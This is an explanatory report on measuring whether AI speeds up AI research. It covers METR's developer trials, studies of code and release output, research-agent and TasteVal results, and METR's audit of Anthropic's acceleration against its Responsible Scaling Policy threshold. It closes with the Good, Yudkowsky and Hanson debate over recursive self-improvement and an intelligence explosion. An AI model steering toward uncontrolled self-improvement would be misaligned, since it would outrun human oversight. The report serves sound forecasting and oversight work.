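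The data can't show which description is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The figures also mostly predate AI that could do much research itself. Jones suggests a more direct test, which is to vary the amount of human or machine effort in particular research tasks and measure how much the final result improves.

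## What trials and field studies find about research output

Most direct tests of how much AI speeds people up come from programming, where every step from writing code to releasing a product leaves a record. Programmers with recent AI tools write far more code, but the gain shrinks at each later step, and in the largest study they released only about 30% more software. There is much less evidence about research itself. AI agents can do the engineering for a research project, and in one test the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts, but people have rejected some of the agents' conclusions.

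### METR's first trial

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 participants, all developers of large open-source projects, listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

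The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Any survey in which people estimate their own speed-up could contain errors of this size.

The setting was hard for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Much of what the developers knew about them was not written down where the AI could find it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warned that small new projects might give a very different result and that better models could soon speed up even these developers, and the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

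### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect. The plausible range is from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

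METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

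Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If she withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

Timing the work had also become difficult because developers often start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but the experiment can't show how much larger.

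Other methods don't require people to give up AI, but they have their own problems. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate how much time seven of its own technical staff saved in January 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with Claude Code. METR calls them a soft upper bound on the staff's real productivity gain. This is reasonable, since people tend to give AI the tasks it does best. METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. On its *Featured Research* page, METR reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times, but says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

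### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to cover a longer period. It follows 802 of the developers at a mid-sized software company, and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for a shared project, and merging it adds the changes to the project. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

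The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He et al. therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their colleagues' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. They are more confident that there was a gain than about its size. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most.

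Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then climbed gradually with use, reaching about twice the old level after nine months. Three new Claude models came out during the study, but He and colleagues couldn't attribute any of the gain to a particular one. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Any sudden gains from better models were too small or too spread out to detect.

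The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra work accumulated at the next step, where colleagues review each change. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

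Quality did not obviously decline. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, but developers did not undo a larger share of changes. However, the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when people check less carefully, and some faults take more than a few months to appear.

Human review of public AI research code has declined similarly, at least among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 collections of code from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users probably account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below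 30%.

### From code to released software

Merged changes are not yet a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release, using data from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

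| Measure of output | Level with AI, relative to the level expected without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Excluding agents that work alone, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, so most of the gain in commits did not carry through to releases. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which is slightly unfair because the 180% includes those agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly.

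The largest drop comes between lines of code and commits. Lines of code grew about six times as much as commits, so each commit became much longer. Some of those lines probably add little, because AI tends to write more code than a person would for the same purpose. Hardly any of the gain is lost between commits and pull requests. After that, people have to review the changes, test the product and decide when it is ready, and the increase falls from 150% for pull requests to 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is only 0.25, which implies a severe bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes.

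Counting releases could miss some progress, since a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of such progress in how much people used new apps. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might have stayed flat even if the new ones were excellent.

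The company that He and colleagues studied could therefore have doubled its pull requests while improving its products much less. Their data don't include the value of the finished software.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a still larger increase, an eightfold rise in code per engineer. The company compares its typical engineer's output with that in 2024, but Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, treats the figure as an average over all contributors, relative to 2021–2024. A few very heavy users can raise an average a lot without changing the typical engineer's output.

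Kwa asked how much more research those engineers and researchers would produce if the new code were as good as the old. In his simplest model, AI helps only with coding, and

uplift = (increase in code output) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

If coding took half of a researcher's time, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's results are similar whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, people would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would move most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the extra code.

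| Elasticity of substitution | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

At the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, coding would have to be about 270 times faster, and researchers would spend under 2% of their time on it. That is hard to believe. The two elasticities are defined slightly differently, but the likely explanations are that code may replace other work more easily at Anthropic, or that much of the extra code may be worth less than Kwa's model assumes.

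Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's 2025 trial, some developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this would reduce Anthropic's increase from 8 times to 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the correction lowers the uplift from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1. Kwa also mentions code that people wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and code they write because working with AI is fun. His central estimate is about 2.5.

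His colleague Nate Rush was less convinced, suggesting that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be only about 2.7 times, which gives an uplift of 1.6 in the simplest model. Another critic argued that most of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which can earn money without advancing research. Staff may also write more code partly because managers can easily see it. A developer who works with agents reported that good product ideas were now the main constraint. His team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

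These objections undermine the claim that uplift must be above 2, but they don't show that it is small. AI probably helps with some work other than coding, and if it made that work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's simplest estimate would rise to 3.2. The argument seems compatible with an uplift of anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Records of how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would narrow the range considerably. Even then, the estimate would cover only each researcher's output, and the pace of AI progress also depends on computing power.

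### Research projects done by agents

Few studies have tested whether faster engineering leads to sound research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and researchers may judge answers that differ from their own more harshly. Still, both projects would have counted as successes if judged on coding alone.

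Agents have done much better on research with a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic had nine Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. In a total of 800 hours, and with about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used perhaps ten times as many working hours, so they weren't necessarily more efficient per hour, but nine agents can complete 800 hours of work in about four days. Anthropic chose the problem and ran the comparison itself, and few research questions can be scored so easily.

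There is not yet good evidence of any gain in laboratory work. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory biology with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main endpoint. This doesn't prove that AI made no difference, and newer models may give better advice, but novices would still have to learn to handle the materials themselves. Experienced biologists might benefit more or less than novices.

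### Choosing the experiments

If agents can do the engineering, choosing good experiments becomes more important. A researcher who reaches the same result with half as many experiments is as useful as one with twice as many chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill with eight unpublished AI research problems. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

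At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts set the standard for the models. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

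Progress looks sudden or steady depending on the measure. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of her final score in 10 hours and needs 30 more for the rest. A model that reaches 90% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A slightly better model that matches her final score after 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier has quadrupled, which matters if computing power is the main limit, but the result is only 11% better.

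The test also suits AI better than most research does, partly because every problem comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, so that they could ignore small improvements that might be luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on.

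None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the model submissions adjusted or combined published methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the test can't show whether models or experts are better at it.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found that models showed less impressive judgement when they had to choose experiments before seeing any results. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another AI system then attempted them all, and three AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The experiments that the models ranked first did better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first one each model had written down. AI may be better at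 learning from one experiment to the next than at recognising a good one in advance, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Better models and slow organisations

METR's 19% slowdown and the laboratory trial's findings are the results most likely to be out of date, because both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents, but better models have come out since and might produce results that the authors would accept. The TasteVal scores could also change within months if models keep improving at their recent rate.

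The pressure on reviewers and the small rise in releases have more to do with how people organise their work. A better model could make both problems worse by producing more code for people to check. He and colleagues suggest that results from studies of AI coding tools differ partly because short studies miss gains that come with months of use. The type of project matters too. In their data, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. This fits with the slowdown METR found in large, old projects.

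However, organisations can change quickly. In about a year, the share of the company's pull requests reviewed by AI rose from a fifth to more than four fifths. If automated reviewers prove reliable, reviewing may stop being the bottleneck even if people get no faster at it. Tests with real users and experiments that take time to run will be harder to speed up this way.

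## Whether AI development itself has sped up

If AI is making AI researchers much more productive, the models they build should be improving faster. Test scores show that the best public models began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024, before AI could do much research. Scores for Anthropic's models suggest a similar acceleration in late 2025, when AI had become far more useful. METR, which audited Anthropic in autumn 2026, thinks AI explains most of the company's current acceleration, but the public can check little of the evidence for that.

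### One score for each model

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress, because the best models can go from failing almost all of it to passing almost all of it within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It relies on a formula much like the one behind METR's time horizons:

logit(p) = a × (model's score − benchmark's difficulty)

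Here p is the fraction of the benchmark that the model gets right, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates better models from worse ones. If a is 0.14, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty gets 80% right, and one 10 points below it gets 20%. Epoch AI looks for the scores and difficulties that best fit all the available results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

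GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. These three rates are too close together to show a second acceleration among public models.

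The change in 2024 probably came from a new way of training models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

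A trend in the best score can also change because a different company takes the lead. Todd describes the same effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, total growth sped up without either company needing to grow faster. Following one company over time is therefore a better way to tell whether AI is speeding up research.

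### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores also leave out models that a company uses but has not released, which are the most likely to be speeding up its research. METR's audit, published on 5 November 2026, covered these models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the audit ran from 12 August to 29 October, included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff.

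The auditors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code by team and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the auditors did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. They relied on the company's scores instead.

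The auditors' main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of the auditors concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

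In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One auditor had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the auditor's work.

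The redactions are a bigger problem, because they removed most of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks among the things METR saw but could not describe. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the audit harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

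METR published a graph of the AECI scores, including those of unreleased models, so outsiders can fit their own trends to it. But they can't fully check METR's explanation of what caused the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Even the full evidence might not settle the cause, because METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

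### What the 1.9 depends on

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to each other.

Suppose the best model solves 50 of 100 tasks one year, 60 the next year and 80 the year after. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, the rate of progress has doubled, but if the last 20 tasks solved are only slightly harder than the 60th, the second gain may have required no more improvement than the first. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, so the benchmark scores alone do not rule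 out a small effect.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison and make 1.9 the better estimate. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning its best models get almost everything right. In the ECI formula, going from 97% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 75%. A few questions can therefore move a strong model's score a long way, and measuring whether progress has sped up depends on the latest models' scores.

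METR gives three main reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic may have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The last reason could make a large difference. On METR's graph, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20, the acceleration is only a factor of 1.45.

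AECI's focus on checkable tasks matters most for research, because reinforcement learning has probably improved performance on those tasks fastest. A model can get much better at debugging code without getting much better at choosing which experiment to run, and AECI would mostly reflect the improvement in debugging.

METR also gives reasons why its figure could be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and a straight line fitted to the whole year would understate the recent rate. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. METR's last reason is that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, but this is a prediction about the coming months and does not mean that the pace in October was higher than estimated.

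### A step at Mythos or a lasting change

One exceptional model could have produced a year with twice the usual progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in spring 2026, scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. If Mythos was a one-time jump, the company may have returned to its old pace afterwards. For the speedup to be lasting, later models would also have to improve faster than the earlier trend.

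The table shows three hypothetical histories with the same total gain over the year. In each, the old rate is 15 points a year and Mythos arrives six months after October 2025. The last history is based on a suggestion in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), where dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

| What changed | Points gained just before Mythos | Just after Mythos | After a year | Gain in the last six months |
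|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old rate | 7.5 | 21.5 | 29 | 7.5 |
| A faster rate from October 2025, with no jump | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29 | 14.5 |
| A jump of 9.3 points, then 1.63 times the old rate | 7.5 | 16.8 | 29 | 12.2 |

The year's total alone is not enough to tell these histories apart. The models that came after Mythos are much more informative, because they should show a gain of about 7.5 points if the old rate returned and at least 12 if it didn't.

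Most of the useful models from that period are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training "Model 2" in July, "Model 3" in August and September, and "Model 4" in September and October. thezvi says these unreleased models rule out a step at Mythos with no other change in pace, which one could argue for from the public models alone. METR similarly found that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

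These models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's graph, and dprkay infers that they share underlying models with those public versions. If so, they confirm already known scores but add little information about the trend. A jump plus a moderately faster rate seems at least as plausible as METR's single bend.

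Neither is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' rule, which requires a jump of ten years ahead of the old trend. Making two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year puts Anthropic only one year ahead. If the faster rate continues, the lead will grow by about another year every year, even if no single step is large.

### What caused the acceleration

Larger training runs are an obvious possible cause of an acceleration, but they could explain it only if computing power had started growing faster. More computing power usually makes a model better, but it was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth is part of the old trend. Suppose computing power had been growing fourfold a year and every fourfold increase added the same number of points. To double the rate of improvement on its own, computing power would have to grow sixteenfold a year.

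METR examined Anthropic's records of training compute in many areas and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is one of the audit's firmest conclusions. METR did not rule out that computing power used for experiments, which helps researchers find better training methods, contributed.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it describes this as very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and other causes add 0.2. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation with the ends of METR's range for the total speedup, 1.3 and 3, gives an AI effect between 1.2 and 2.1.

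The faster trend is hard to explain mainly by AI, because it starts in October 2025 and Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work as late as February 2026. Mythos also could not have helped to build itself, and Anthropic at the time attributed that model's gains to human efforts. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks that AI's share has grown since.

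That is possible, but if progress has followed a straight line since October 2025, the other causes must have faded about as quickly as AI's help increased. A new training method could produce this pattern if it brought a burst of improvements and then stopped producing them. Otherwise, the pace should have kept rising during the year, and the signs of recent increases that METR found would be the first evidence of that.

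Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up, since new employees can raise the pace for a while even if each person is no more productive than before. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Another explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), is that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models. Separate trends for each company show that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Each company's rate roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI agents in 2024 were not good enough to do much research, so nobody credits them with OpenAI's acceleration. If reasoning training could double OpenAI's rate without agents, it might have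 done the same for Anthropic a year later.

This explanation fits the public scores well. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents could double the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. Instead, the best public score rose at almost the same rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as in the previous year. However, the evidence for a lasting change at Anthropic came largely from unreleased models, and OpenAI has unreleased models too. OpenAI's progress might also have slowed without agents, if improvements to its training methods were becoming harder to find.

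Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. For this explanation to hold, the gains would have to come from expanding this kind of training, not from adopting it. Anthropic's records presumably show when that expansion happened. Outsiders can't tell how much weight METR gave this possibility, because Anthropic probably redacted the relevant figures.

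Ramez Naam doubts there has been any general acceleration. In September 2026, he argued that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's later figures weaken this argument, because its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, although the two sets of tasks may differ. Naam also argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rise much faster than usefulness at work, which is one of METR's reservations about AECI. This limits what a rise in AECI can prove, but does not explain why AECI began rising faster in late 2025.

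### Staff who feel twelve times faster

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji reactions on how much more productive AI made them. In October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12 times. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering and because individual productivity differs from the speed of a whole company. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so even careful answers can be badly wrong.

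The twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right, however. Suppose that 45% of the time it takes to develop a better model is spent waiting for computers to finish training runs and experiments. If staff did the other 55% twelve times as fast, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Staff may also be counting work they would not have done without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Someone who tries ten ideas instead of one may feel ten times as productive, but the best of the ten may be only slightly better than the one she would have chosen.

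Anthropic had already used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also noted that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR thinks this is roughly what it found at Anthropic five months later.

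Better surveys might help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and recommends that an outside organisation question employees, managers and leaders. It also recommends that senior people estimate precisely defined quantities, such as how much faster research would go if AI affected only people's labour. METR's interviews partly met the first recommendation, but the public version of its audit can't replace estimates from senior people.

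### Why the work Claude leads is not enough

A short calculation shows why help with ordinary work matters so much. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research work in Anthropic's index. By Amdahl's law, removing that work entirely would give a speed-up of at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

That is less than the 1.7 that METR's estimates imply for AI's effect. If both figures are right, AI must also have sped up work that people still led. That work would need to go only about 1.25 times as fast to reach 1.7 overall, or 1.5 times as fast to reach 2, if the 26% took no time at all. This agrees with METR's interviews, which indicated that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

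The real limit could be higher than 1.35, because the 26% is based on current staff time and so leaves out hours that AI has already saved. Suppose Claude has cut staff time by two-thirds on the tasks it leads. In every 100 hours of work today, those tasks take 26 hours and all other tasks take 74. Without Claude, the tasks it leads would have taken 78 hours, about half of a total of 152. Reducing their staff time to zero would therefore make research about twice as fast as it was before Claude.

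A doubling is also harder to achieve because AECI rises partly through larger training runs, and METR found that their growth had not sped up. If half of the old progress came from larger runs and half from better methods, progress in methods would have to triple for total progress to double. AI would then have to speed up staff by much more than 1.5 times, unless the other causes contributed more than METR thinks. METR expected that an overall acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends on computing power and good ideas tend to become harder to find.

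The calculation shows that the tasks Claude leads are unlikely to explain a doubling on their own. Small time savings across the other three quarters of the work could matter more than fully automating a few tasks, so the calculation cannot show that METR's estimate is too high.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

Anthropic has published several estimates of how much its AI development has sped up in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it adds data from newer unreleased models.

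The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are not evidence that progress sped up further within a few weeks, because the Opus figure was a minimum and all three are within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But each new set of models moved the estimate in the same direction, which would be less likely if Mythos had been a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. According to Brinsa, its public August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have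 been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the audit, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the audit and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

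Anthropic has reasons to be careful with this judgement. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress may appeal to investors, but crossing a safety threshold could draw their attention to risks they would rather avoid. Because these pressures conflict, they don't indicate whether a biased estimate would be too high or too low.

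On the day METR published its audit, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. A factor of 2 is well inside METR's interval, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether Anthropic has passed it. The answer will depend heavily on how the company defines progress, which earlier period it compares against, and how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI.

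## Whether AI that improves AI would make the change sudden

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, each improvement could arrive sooner than the last. This acceleration could also fade, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. According to the most careful public estimate, from September 2026, the feedback between AI and research is too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own, but that estimate depends on a few very uncertain numbers.

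### The debate before there was any data

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Good assumed that each improvement would make the next one possible without much more effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, examined this assumption in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He took human evolution as evidence that the return is high, because our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years and natural selection doesn't seem to have needed ever more effort for each gain. Unlike people, who can't redesign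 their own brains, AI could rewrite its own software. Yudkowsky has compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows explosively if each split atom causes slightly more than one other to split on average, and dies out if it causes slightly less than one.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected AI to advance through many separate tools made by many firms. Because firms buy from and copy each other, he thought it unlikely that one project could improve itself far beyond the rest of the world. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) suggested that the world economy might one day double in a week to a month, with growth coming from the whole economy rather than one machine. So far, he seems to have been right that several companies would keep pace with each other, but wrong about separate tools, since the same few models now write code, prove theorems and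 analyse data.

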